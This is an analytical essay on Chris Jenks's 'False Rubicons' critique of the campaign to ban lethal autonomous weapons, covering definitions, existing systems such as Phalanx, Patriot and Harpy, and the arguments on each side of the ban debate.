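# Chris Jenks's "False Rubicons" critique of the call to ban lethal autonomous weapons

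## What the Campaign asked for and what weapons could already do

Chris Jenks is a law professor at Southern Methodist University who specializes in the law of armed conflict. His article *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, published in the Pepperdine Law Review in December 2016, criticizes the international campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These are usually defined as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners described such weapons as a line humanity had yet to cross. Jenks replied that armed forces had been using them since 1980, and he called the line a false Rubicon. Julius Caesar started a civil war by crossing the Rubicon river, and its name now means a point of no return. Jenks accused the campaigners of inciting a moral panic, a sociological term for public alarm out of proportion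 to the threat, and of failing to specify which existing weapons their ban would cover. Instead of a ban, he proposed a moratorium on weapons designed primarily to kill people.

Jenks already held a version of this view in 2013, when he called a ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted" in SMU's *Skynet is already here*, while adding that he was not advocating the weapons' use. The 2016 article develops the charge that a ban is belated.

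### The call for a ban

The call that Jenks answered began on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch published jointly with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. In announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons preemptively, before anyone had fielded them. It described them as "future weapons" that would be able to choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Its two main objections were that the weapons would lack the human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians, and that the law would deter less because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm the weapons did.

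The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign) followed in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that this coalition of non-governmental organisations, which Human Rights Watch then coordinated, wanted governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons preemptively, so that nobody could develop, make or use them. When the coalition launched, Human Rights Watch (2013) said a ban had to come before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine make it impossible to stop". A government gives up little by renouncing a weapon it does not have, but much more if the weapon is already installed on its ships. So it matters a great deal to the Campaign's case whether such weapons already exist.

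The other founding document was Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, wrote it as the UN special rapporteur, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council. He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and was more cautious than the campaigners. He thought they might comply with the laws of war in some settings, such as when set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield, but probably not in others, such as when they had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. He asked for a pause because he worried that little may be known about a technology's risks before someone develops it, and that vested interests may stand in the way of controlling it afterwards.

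Heyns wanted every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous weapons until an international framework for them was in place. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year, and he placed the burden of proof on anyone who wished to deploy the weapons.

A moratorium of this kind differs from a ban in more than length. The Campaign wanted a standing prohibition that also covered development. Heyns asked each government to impose its own halt, and his list of activities to halt began with testing. He left open whether the eventual framework would allow some of the weapons. Public debate blurred the two demands. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged all countries to adopt Heyns's moratorium, and SMU's article on Jenks described the Heyns report first as an appeal for "a global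 ban" and, a few lines later, as a call for a moratorium.

### The forum in Geneva

Governments took up the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its parties restrict particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols, including ones on incendiary weapons and unexploded munitions left after wars. In November 2013, 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the work since 2016.

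The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any state, including any of the large military powers, can block a text. Any text that passes therefore has those powers' assent. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines altogether got around the consensus rule by negotiating the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW.

### "Select and engage"

Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a policy containing the definition that most of the later argument has used. The policy counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Selecting means determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be attacked, and engaging means carrying out the attack.

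The Pentagon reissued the policy in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, describes this in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as its first major revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new definition drops the word "human" before "operator" but that the policy defines an operator as a person. The 2012 glossary already defined the term that way, so the edit didn't change the definition's substance. In 2026 the White House ordered another review and update within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats that order as an opportunity to tighten the terms.

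The American categories rest on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the weapon's technological sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. A simple machine can therefore qualify as an autonomous weapon when an advanced one does not. Taranis, a British prototype of a jet-propelled combat drone included in Heyns's report, could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself but could attack a target only when mission command authorised it. Used in that way, Taranis does not meet the American definition, although a gun designed in the 1970s does. Jenks (2014) made the same point in the slides for a talk, *Human Placebos & The Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, defining LAWS in almost the Pentagon's words and noting beside the definition that they were "not new" and that autonomy was "not AI".

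Under the American scheme, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person is watching it and can stop it, provided it does not need that person's input to fire. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised system, and Heyns and others say the human is "on the loop". A weapon counts as merely semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected the individual target or a "specific target group". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of such a group, and excludes general classes of target, such as a model of tank.

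The policy built on these definitions allows autonomous weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Heyns welcomed this requirement as "a form of moratorium". Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review. In 2012 the exemption did not cover systems that selected humans as targets. The 2023 text limits it to "materiel targets", meaning equipment.

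Heyns endorsed the select-and-engage definition and said that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch used it. He also wrote that robots with "full lethal autonomy" had not yet been deployed, but listed weapons already in service with "various degrees of autonomy and lethality", including Phalanx and Harpy.

### How four weapons find and attack a target

**Phalanx** is a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. When the crew judges that the ship is under threat, it switches the gun to automatic mode, accepting in advance that the gun will fire on whatever meets the programmed criteria. A search radar then sweeps the air around the ship, and a computer compares the speed and course of each object detected with those of an incoming attack. If the object is fast enough and closing on the ship, a second radar tracks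 it, the mount turns towards it, and the gun opens fire once it is within about a mile. The radar follows both the outgoing rounds and the target so that the computer can correct the aim until the target is destroyed or no longer a threat.

An engagement takes seconds. The targets, in Heyns's description, are threats "such as anti-ship missiles and aircraft", and the gun covers only a small circle around the ship while the crew leaves it switched on. Sailors can stop it at any time, but it is less clear whether they could do so usefully during an engagement. Heyns warned that the power to override may be limited in practice, because the machine's calculations are too fast for a supervisor to follow and the supervisor may not have access to the information behind them. In such cases, he argued, the human is effectively out of the loop.

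**Patriot** is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It covers a much larger area, with interceptors that fly for tens of kilometres. Soldiers decide where to place the battery and which way its radar faces. They also enter the criteria its computer uses to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, such as the routes friendly pilots will fly and the coded radio replies their aircraft give when challenged. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its speed, height and path, checks it against those criteria and ranks it by the danger it poses.

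In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery launches nothing until an operator gives the command. In automatic mode, it launches at any object classed as a threat unless an operator intervenes first. The hardware is the same, but only automatic mode meets the select-and-engage definition. Just Security concludes from newer drones that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on what it can do and partly on what its owners allow it to do. The battery can monitor for threats for as long as its crew keeps it running, but operators may have very little time to veto a launch, especially against a ballistic missile. Patriot is an anti-materiel weapon, designed to attack objects, but aircraft usually have people in them. In 2013, Jenks cited Patriot to show that defensive autonomous systems had already killed people by mistake, since batteries had misidentified American and British military aircraft and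 shot them down.

**Harpy.** The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area in search of a target. It attacks radars, chiefly those that guide air defences. Before launch, the crew chooses the search area and loads the kinds of radar signal that count as hostile. Harpy then flies to the area and can circle there for as long as its fuel lasts, with a receiver tuned to those signals. When the receiver picks up a match, the aircraft dives into the source and explodes.

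Unlike Phalanx and Patriot, which guard places where their own side's troops are, Harpy flies over enemy territory, and its crew may not know which radar it will strike, or whether it will strike one at all. Heyns lists it as a "fire-and-forget" weapon, one that needs no guidance from its crew after launch, so the decision to launch is in effect the last human decision. The Pentagon also calls ordinary homing missiles "fire-and-forget", but it counts them as semi-autonomous because an operator has picked the target beforehand. Harpy's operator has picked only a type of target, which is too general under the 2023 definitions. Just Security therefore calls Harpy "arguably" an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. The qualification seems right, because a crew that sent one against a single radar whose position it already knew would have selected the target itself.

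**Mines** are the oldest and by far the simplest of the four. Someone chooses the spot, lays the mine and arms it, and after that a trigger detonates it without an operator. In an anti-personnel mine, the trigger is usually a pressure plate that a person steps on or a tripwire that a person walks into. An anti-vehicle mine needs a much heavier load. Many sea mines react to a ship's magnetism or noise. A mine can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a tank from a loaded truck of similar weight.

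A mine covers only the few metres around it, but it can remain active for decades, long after the army that laid it has left. Some types switch themselves off after a set period. The only way to stop the others from exploding is to find and clear them. Read literally, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" comes close to describing a mine, if being stepped on counts as selecting a target. The Pentagon avoided the question by excluding mines by name from its policy in 2012 and again in 2023. Heyns cited mines as a precedent for restraint, writing that machines should not have the power of life and death over human beings and that this was among the reasons states had banned landmines.

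## Jenks's case against a preemptive ban

A definition that comes close to covering a landmine is a hazardous basis for a prohibition, and Jenks built his 2016 article on that difficulty. Set out in steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. What should worry people about these weapons is their ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention.
2. More than thirty countries have used weapons with that ability since 1980.
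3. The Campaign cannot say which of those weapons its ban would cover.
4. The line that the Campaign warns against crossing is therefore false, because weapons crossed it long ago.
5. The Campaign has alarmed governments about future weapons without sorting out the present ones, and so the talks in Geneva have stagnated.

### Facts and judgements in the argument

Armed forces have long used such weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have used them. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the usual definition of autonomous weapons also covers certain anti-armour weapons and many self-guided munitions, and critics of autonomous weapons use much the same definition as the Pentagon.

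In the abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, Jenks added that the weapons more than 30 militaries had used "largely without controversy" were defensive and anti-materiel. A government that accepts a gun for shooting down missiles has not necessarily accepted a machine that shoots people, so the long absence of controversy over Phalanx is poor evidence of how anyone would react to weapons that target people.

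Jenks wanted attention on particular functions because he thought that "fully autonomous" systems did not exist and perhaps never would. But treating selecting and engaging targets as the functions that matter is a disputable judgement. Phalanx and Harpy both perform them, yet Phalanx defends the ship that carries it, while Harpy searches for targets over enemy territory for hours. Someone could reasonably care more about the kind of target, or about how far and how long the weapon travels, than about those shared functions.

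The charge that the Campaign could not specify which weapons it wanted to ban is partly right. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) quotes the Campaign's original call for action, which expressed concern about weapons "that operate on their own without human supervision". Read literally, that wording excludes Phalanx and Patriot, whose crews supervise them, and includes Harpy, so the Campaign did have a rough test in 2013. Its later wording was more precise but worse at identifying the weapons it wanted to ban. By 2021 it was describing systems that can apply force for a period after activation without additional human approval, with sensors determining the object, time and place of the attack. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that description. When a journalist asked about Patriot, the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said that it was "absolutely not" within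 the ban, but that governments would decide the definitions.

Jenks's argument is weakest on the Geneva talks. In December 2016, the month his article appeared, the CCW's parties agreed to make the talks formal, as Jenks himself recorded in *The Gathering Swarm* (2017). He had a better case on substance, since only 19 of the 89 countries involved wanted the Campaign's ban, according to Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*. Russia had objected that the talks would help "only when we have developed a clear understanding of the subject under discussion".

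His remark seems to support Jenks, but he also told Inverse that some states were engaged in "willful confusion" because they cared more about being seen to reach an agreement than about reaching one. If he was right, a sharper definition from the Campaign would have removed an excuse but not the reluctance behind it. Under a consensus rule, a few reluctant states can block an agreement.

Even if every factual claim in the argument is true, it shows only that selecting and engaging targets is not a new threshold. Other thresholds may remain. An essay from the Dakota Digital Academy, for example, places the Rubicon at giving robotic weapons the decision to kill humans on the battlefield. Phalanx's decades of service against missiles do not show that armed forces have crossed that threshold.

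The "conceptual cul-de-sac" in Jenks's title seems to refer to the dead end into which he thought the Campaign had led the debate. In his view, the Campaign had persuaded the world to fear weapons that did not exist, for reasons that applied equally to some existing weapons. It could neither include those existing weapons in a ban, because no navy would give up its missile defences, nor explain why it left them out. Jenks also uses the phrase "moral panic" in the title to accuse the Campaign over how it reached this position.

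### The charge of moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with a study of how the British press and courts reacted to mods and rockers, two youth groups whose seaside scuffles the newspapers had exaggerated. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, who wrote a standard account of the concept, describe it as "widespread concern over a nonexistent or minor moral threat". A criminology textbook chapter by Burke, in *The Myth of Moral Panics*, lists the signs of one. Public fear and state action greatly exceed the objective threat, and people blame a specific individual or group for it. Distorted media campaigns feed the fear, which often arises quickly and then fluctuates. The pressure to "do something" commonly produces legislation.

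Jenks's evidence is the language used by campaigners and the United Nations. In his Oxford abstract, he quotes the claims that the weapons are "almost a reality" and "will leave humans utterly defenceless", and calls moral panic "effective marketing".

The evidence best supports the part of the charge about the media. Solovyeva and Hynek cite an article in *The Guardian* that recommended *The Terminator* and other films about murderous machines as a timely warning about artificial intelligence, to enjoy "before it's too late". Science fiction imagery also appeared at the first Geneva meeting in May 2014, where Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, photographed it.

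Most of the other marks of a moral panic are missing. The Campaign's villain is a class of weapon, and the institutions that would field it are among the most powerful in the world, unlike the mods and rockers. The alarm has lasted more than a decade. It also did not rush anyone into legislating. At that first meeting, seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists gave differing views to delegates from 87 countries, as Carpenter recounts in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

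That leaves disproportion, which is central to the concept but the hardest part to test here, because nobody can measure the harm done by weapons that nobody has fielded. Jenks can fairly say that the Campaign had no measurement either. But he went on to propose a halt to weapons designed primarily to kill people, which is an odd recommendation if he thought the threat was minor or nonexistent.

Garland, in *On the concept of moral panic*, argues that the term lost some of its subtlety and power as it became popular. Jenks seems to have used it in the popular sense, to mean scaremongering. Gregory McNeal had similarly accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics" in *Forbes* before the Campaign's launch. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, writes in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (New Paradigms Forum) that activists chose the "killer robots" imagery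 because it provokes emotion and cuts debate short.

Carpenter tested the complaint soon after the launch and reported the results in Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. She reasoned that if the label is a scare tactic, people should fear the weapons more when they hear it. Through the polling firm YouGov, she asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about handing targeting decisions to machines, using dry military language about weapons for half of them and "lethal robots" for the other half. She also asked about support for a ban campaign, using either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The differences between wordings fell within the margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons under either wording, and nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling public concern and had not manufactured it.

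This is good evidence against the narrow claim that the phrase itself frightens people, but weaker evidence about the wider claim. Respondents who read "autonomous weapons" had grown up with the same films as the others, including *Terminator*, and changing a word in a questionnaire cannot remove the influence of those films.

Carpenter's later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), examines that deeper influence. She interviewed leading advocates and attended key campaign events as a participant-observer, because scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely checked it by observation. She explores and extends "constitutive" theories, which hold that stories help form the ideas people use to understand an issue, whether or not they push opinion in one direction. Her earlier conversations with campaigners, however, had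 suggested that they used the label "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, and she thought it had worked.

In their paper, Solovyeva and Hynek, two security scholars at Charles University in Prague, examine whether that success helped the Campaign. They start from securitization, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat that calls for emergency measures. They call it over-securitization when advocates, not always on purpose, make a problem appear far more urgent and important than one would expect from a debate among experts. Using discourse analysis, they collected statements and images from the Campaign and its allies, grouped similar ones to find the main actors and themes, and then looked for contradictions.

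The paper describes two ways in which the Campaign's message became less coherent. The first is "hybridization", the spread of the message through an ever larger and more mixed coalition. Scientists, company heads, governments and UN officials all took it up, including more than 4,500 researchers who signed a 2015 open letter, and the Campaign lost control of the message. The second is "grafting", in which advocates attach the new issue to older fears and precedents, such as weapons of mass destruction or the Terminator. Both strengthened the stigma but made it less clear what would be banned, so opponents could dismiss the call more easily. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers each won a treaty in much less than ten years, while this one had none after a decade.

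These scholars share Jenks's complaint about confusion and explain the mechanism more fully, but they say they do not dispute the case for a ban or the Campaign's ethical goals. Their evidence illustrates the mechanism better than it proves it. They chose texts they considered representative rather than a complete set, and no set of texts can show how the talks would have gone with more sober slogans. Another possible explanation for the missing treaty is that large military powers can block one in the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside it, where those powers could not block them.

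### Deadly accidents and human error

Three years before the article, Jenks supported his case by pointing to accidents in which, by SMU's account of his view, defensive systems had "mistakenly taken human life in armed conflict". He cited the two aircraft shot down by Patriot batteries and a South African "robot cannon" that killed nine soldiers.

Jenks placed one Patriot shootdown in each of the two Gulf wars, but both happened in the 2003 war. Inverse gives that year for the British loss, in which the system mistook a Royal Air Force jet for a missile and killed two airmen. A Patriot shot down the American aircraft, a Navy fighter, less than two weeks later.

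Jenks's argument requires that these were failures of an autonomous weapon, which depends on whether the batteries were in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, if a soldier trusts the computer's wrong label and orders the launch, both human error and machine error contribute to the failure.

The South African case supports Jenks's argument less. An anti-aircraft gun fired on the soldiers around it during a training exercise in October 2007, so this was not a death in armed conflict. It is uncertain whether the gun's automatic targeting played any part, and Jenks himself used the word "malfunctioning". If the gun fired because a part had broken, it did not select anyone as a target.

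The Patriot cases support Jenks's claim that a ban on future weapons comes late, since machines of roughly this kind were already killing people by mistake. But a campaigner for a ban could cite the same cases to show that the danger is real.

Jenks argued in 2013 that people make mistakes too when they choose targets, and that a ban would take no account of how unreliable their judgment can be. Third Way's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101* gives an example from 1988, when an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was under human supervision at the time, and the think tank concludes that human review would not guarantee better results.

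Jenks also borrowed a remark from Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, that robots took no lives in the Second World War, Rwanda or Cambodia and "mankind did that all on its own". This is a poor argument, because the people who organised those massacres would also have programmed any robots used in them.

His more serious point was that machines might one day distinguish combatants from civilians more accurately than soldiers do, and from further away, and so kill fewer civilians. He called this "at least possible". Solovyeva and Hynek list what made the task hard in research of that period: a man with a rifle may look like a man with a walking stick, insurgents pose as civilians, and some fighters are wounded or have surrendered. Software has become far better at recognising objects since then, so mistaking a walking stick for a rifle is less of a concern. The other difficulties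 concern what a person is doing and intends, and a better camera does not resolve them. They arise mostly when the target is a person, and not when it is a missile closing on a ship at high speed.

### A moratorium on weapons designed to kill people

Jenks bases his alternative to a ban on that difference, proposing a moratorium on LAWS "designed primarily to lethally target personnel". This softens the position he took in 2013, when he objected to an outright ban without proposing an alternative.

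Jenks thought a narrower rule would fare better, partly because it was unrealistic to expect states to retire weapons they already had as well as forgo new ones. A rule limited to anti-personnel weapons would require them to retire very little. He also told Inverse that a more focused definition might make a ban more appealing, or make it hard for a government to refuse to sign without revealing its intentions. A state can justify refusing a ban that covers Phalanx by saying it is protecting its sailors, but it would need a different reason to refuse a ban limited to anti-personnel weapons.

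The moratorium would allow Phalanx, Patriot, Harpy and their successors. It would also allow offensive weapons against objects, which Jenks expected to arrive gradually. In his slides, he predicted that armed forces would develop autonomous weapons first where civilians were least at risk, starting in water, then at high altitude, then on land. His example in 2013 was an anti-submarine system, because there are "really no civilian submarines". By 2017 he thought that offensive systems would eventually be widely used in direct combat, and that driverless cars and robotic surgery would probably change how the public saw the risk. A moratorium suits that outlook better than a ban, because governments can lift it if attitudes change.

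The words "designed primarily" are a problem because aircraft, tanks and ships have crews, so a weapon designed to destroy them routinely kills people. Under Jenks's wording, a drone that hunted tanks by itself would count as anti-materiel and would be allowed, even when it killed the soldiers inside.

Some weapons have no primary target. The Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov has presented a fire-control module that fits all of its combat modules. According to reports that Solovyeva and Hynek treat with caution, the module's autonomous mode distinguishes humans from machines, selects which to attack first and opens fire on either. Kalashnikov could truthfully call it an anti-vehicle weapon that also works against infantry.

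Jenks's wording shifted on this point. The article refers to what a weapon is designed for, while the Oxford abstract refers to weapons whose "primary use" is to target personnel. A test based on design would allow a munition built to find trucks, even if its owner later loaded it with software for finding people, whereas a test based on use would prohibit that munition once someone had established how its owner used it. Establishing use can be hard. For example, a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had been programmed in Libya to attack without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer maintains that a human stays in the loop during attacks.

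## The case for a ban despite the weapons already in use

Few scholars have answered Jenks's article by name. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, gave the most direct reply in an interview with Inverse in early 2017. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) rebuts sixteen objections to a ban, including several similar to Jenks's, but it cannot be a reply to his article because it came out six days earlier.

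### Whether the ban would cover Patriot

Wareham said that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the ban, but she did not say what distinguished it from the weapons she wanted to prohibit. It cannot be that they select and engage targets, because Patriot also does so in automatic mode. She also said that governments decide the definitions, and if so, the Campaign could not promise that they would leave Patriot out.

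A fairer reading of her is that advocates say what they want and governments write the treaty, often settling the exact definition last. Human Rights Watch points out that the first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty took its definition of an anti-personnel mine from an earlier CCW protocol, and that negotiators were still debating the wording at the final conference. The talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions began with a commitment to prohibit cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and diplomats decided only at the end which munitions that covered.

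This is a good answer to the view that states must define LAWS before they can negotiate. It is a weaker answer to Jenks, because in both of those cases the diplomats were arguing about weapons that armies already held. For autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch relied on a "common understanding" among the governments that had spoken publicly. The first element of that understanding was that the weapons did not yet exist, which Jenks disputed.

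Wareham distrusted narrower bans, which she said "can end up being rabbit holes". But a ban that leaves out Patriot is already narrower than the select-and-engage definition. She had in effect conceded that some weapons meeting that definition are acceptable, and the remaining dispute was over which ones.

### Automatic defences and Harpy

Human Rights Watch had offered a rule years earlier for leaving some existing weapons out of a ban. *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report, set apart "automatic weapons defense systems", which sense an incoming missile or rocket and respond automatically. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) gave as examples Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and C-RAM, an American system that defends land bases against rockets and mortar shells. Human Rights Watch did not envision its ban covering these systems, because they were defensive, their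 targets were objects, and they carried out only "a pre-programmed sequence of operations or moves in a structured environment", a phrase it took from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

Jenks overstated his case when he wrote that the Campaign could not specify which current weapons it would ban. One of its leading members had named three that it would not ban, and their category came from a report that Jenks's article treats as one of the Campaign's two main sources.

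Human Rights Watch itself calls automation and autonomy "different ends of the same spectrum", so the distinction is one of degree, though it can still be large. A ship's radar that looks for objects approaching at missile speed at sea has few chances to mistake a civilian for its target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the law of war, gives a fuller account of what makes present use tolerable. It wants a new treaty, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts Jenks's main factual premise that autonomous weapons are already in use. Mines, certain loitering munitions, Phalanx-type close-in guns and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets all meet its definition of autonomous weapons or have modes that do. But armed forces typically use them only against objects such as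 missiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.

The ICRC also wants to limit how long such weapons operate, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target or the moment of the strike. To obey the law, a commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The longer it runs and the further it travels, the more circumstances can change between activation and strike.

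Harpy clearly has only one of these features, since its target is a military radar. The signal it homes in on can identify a radar but cannot show whether civilians live nearby, and during its long flight nobody supervises it or clears civilians from the land below. The exemption for automatic defences does not cover it either, because it searches for its targets. Its program is as fixed as that of Phalanx, so the phrase "pre-programmed sequence" cannot distinguish the two, and the distinction depends entirely on the words "structured environment".

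Jenks's criticism is strongest in the case of Harpy. Human Rights Watch insists that people must control the selection and engagement of targets in each individual attack, and that control over a weapon's design and deployment is not enough. A Harpy crew controls only the deployment, so the ban would cover Harpy by this test. But Human Rights Watch had said in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", when Harpy was already about twenty years old. The exemption keeps Phalanx out of the ban, but a ban that covered Harpy would not be wholly preemptive.

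Some critics of the ban proposed allowing fully autonomous weapons only where they would endanger few civilians, such as in deserts, under the sea or against rockets in flight. Human Rights Watch replied that armies rarely confine a weapon to the setting used to justify it. Defenders of cluster munitions had cited lone military targets in empty deserts, but armed forces used the weapons widely in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Jenks's own forecast that autonomous weapons will spread from the water to high altitude and then to land gives this worry some support. The automatic defences are a more reassuring case, because when C-RAM brought the Phalanx gun ashore, including into Baghdad, the gun was still used to shoot down rockets and shells.

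### The landmine precedent

The Mine Ban Treaty shows that a weapon can be prohibited even after many armed forces have used it for decades. It is a counterexample to Jenks's view that it is unrealistic to expect states to retire weapons they already have. In the 1990s, armies around the world held anti-personnel mines and considered them lawful and useful. Human Rights Watch recalls that opponents of a ban often said a treaty would never be possible. In 1997, more than a hundred governments signed one, promising to stop using the mines and to destroy their stocks.

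The landmine precedent gives less support to a ban adopted in advance. Campaigners against mines had figures from field hospitals, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and studies that cast doubt on the mines' military value, but nothing comparable exists for Phalanx or Harpy. The mine ban treaty's record also partly supports Jenks's realism. Russia, China, India and the United States never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because of the threat from Russia. Navies would be even less willing to give up their missile defences than these states are to give up mines.

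Supporters of acting early cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before armies had begun to deploy the weapons. This may be the better answer to the false Rubicon, because armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol left those uses alone. Governments prohibited one use of a familiar technology, and nobody thought that the older lasers in service made the line false. The comparison is limited, though, because anyone can recognise blinding as an injury, whereas a bullet from an autonomous gun makes the same wound as any other bullet.

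The mine treaty also offers a precedent for Jenks's distinction between targets. It bans anti-personnel mines and leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, much as his moratorium would stop weapons aimed at people and allow those aimed at objects. But his moratorium covers weapons "designed primarily" to target people, and this wording repeats a problem that the treaty's negotiators dealt with. They took their first definition from a CCW protocol, which covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near. The final treaty omits "primarily", a word that might have protected dual-purpose mines.

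### Clear cases and an unclear border

Supporters of a ban can also concede that nobody knows exactly where automatic ends and autonomous begins, but argue that this matters little. The law of war already relies on imprecise boundaries. It forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage expected, and the usual test is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. No formula defines where excess begins, but flattening an apartment block to kill one sentry is clearly excessive. Similarly, a gun that fires at missiles differs from a drone that searches a town for men to shoot, even if other weapons are hard to classify.

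That is correct, and so the Campaign's inability to classify every weapon does not show that there is no line. But Phalanx and Harpy clearly select and engage targets. The Campaign's difficulty was that its definition plainly covered weapons it did not want to ban, and pointing out that definitions have borderline cases does not solve that. Supporters of a ban first need a different criterion. If the criterion is whether the weapon targets people, Phalanx is clearly permitted and the town-searching drone is clearly forbidden, with real doubt only about cases in between.

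The unclear border between automatic and autonomous weapons also weakens one of the arguments for a ban over regulation. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban is easier to enforce because nobody has to determine, for each use, whether a weapon complied with the rules. But if automatic defences are exempt, someone must still determine whether a given weapon is automatic or autonomous. The answer may depend on its software or on the mode its crew has chosen, and an autonomous drone can look just like a remotely piloted one.

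### From forbidden weapons to forbidden targets

In 2020 Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists whose position was much closer to the Campaign's than Jenks's was, also criticised its strategy. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the Campaign's founding organisations. They compared how the Campaign and the earlier efforts against blinding lasers and landmines described the problem, built support and chose a forum. They found the Campaign's coalition-building sound but thought it had copied its message from campaigns against a different sort of weapon. A landmine is a recognisable object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and crews can switch on for only some tasks. They also thought the "killer robots" label made the problem sound futuristic, and they counted Harpy as a fully autonomous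 weapon already in operation.

Jenks had made most of these points, although the two do not cite him. They drew a different conclusion. They still wanted binding law, but they recommended a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force instead of a ban on a category of weapon. Sauer defends the same rule in *Stepping back from the brink* as difficult but feasible. The two also advised campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, since better technology might overturn it. They thought it was a stronger objection that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

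A duty of control largely avoids Jenks's demand for a list of banned weapons, because it applies to all weapons. A crew can satisfy it with Phalanx by the way it uses the gun. But it is still hard to define "meaningful" control, a concept that Rosert and Sauer admitted was still fuzzy. Their argument from dignity doesn't apply to a machine that shoots down missiles, so it again depends on the distinction between people and objects as targets.

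The Campaign was already moving towards a duty of control in 2019. It now calls itself Stop Killer Robots. In November 2026, the website that carried its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* summarised its policy as a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force". The older slogan still appears alongside this, in a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots".

In May 2021 the Red Cross adopted a more specific position, recommending a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on the use of any autonomous weapons against people (ICRC 2022). It calls this a "two-tier" approach because it would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons without banning them (ICRC 2026). In August 2026 the organisation's president and the UN secretary-general warned that "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" was a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call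 for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

Jenks's examples do not show that this line is false, since Phalanx and Harpy attack objects rather than people. Landmines are a harder case because the ICRC classes them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, so by its own account armies crossed the line long ago with anti-personnel mines. Most states have since given up those mines by treaty, which suggests that crossing such a line can be reversed.

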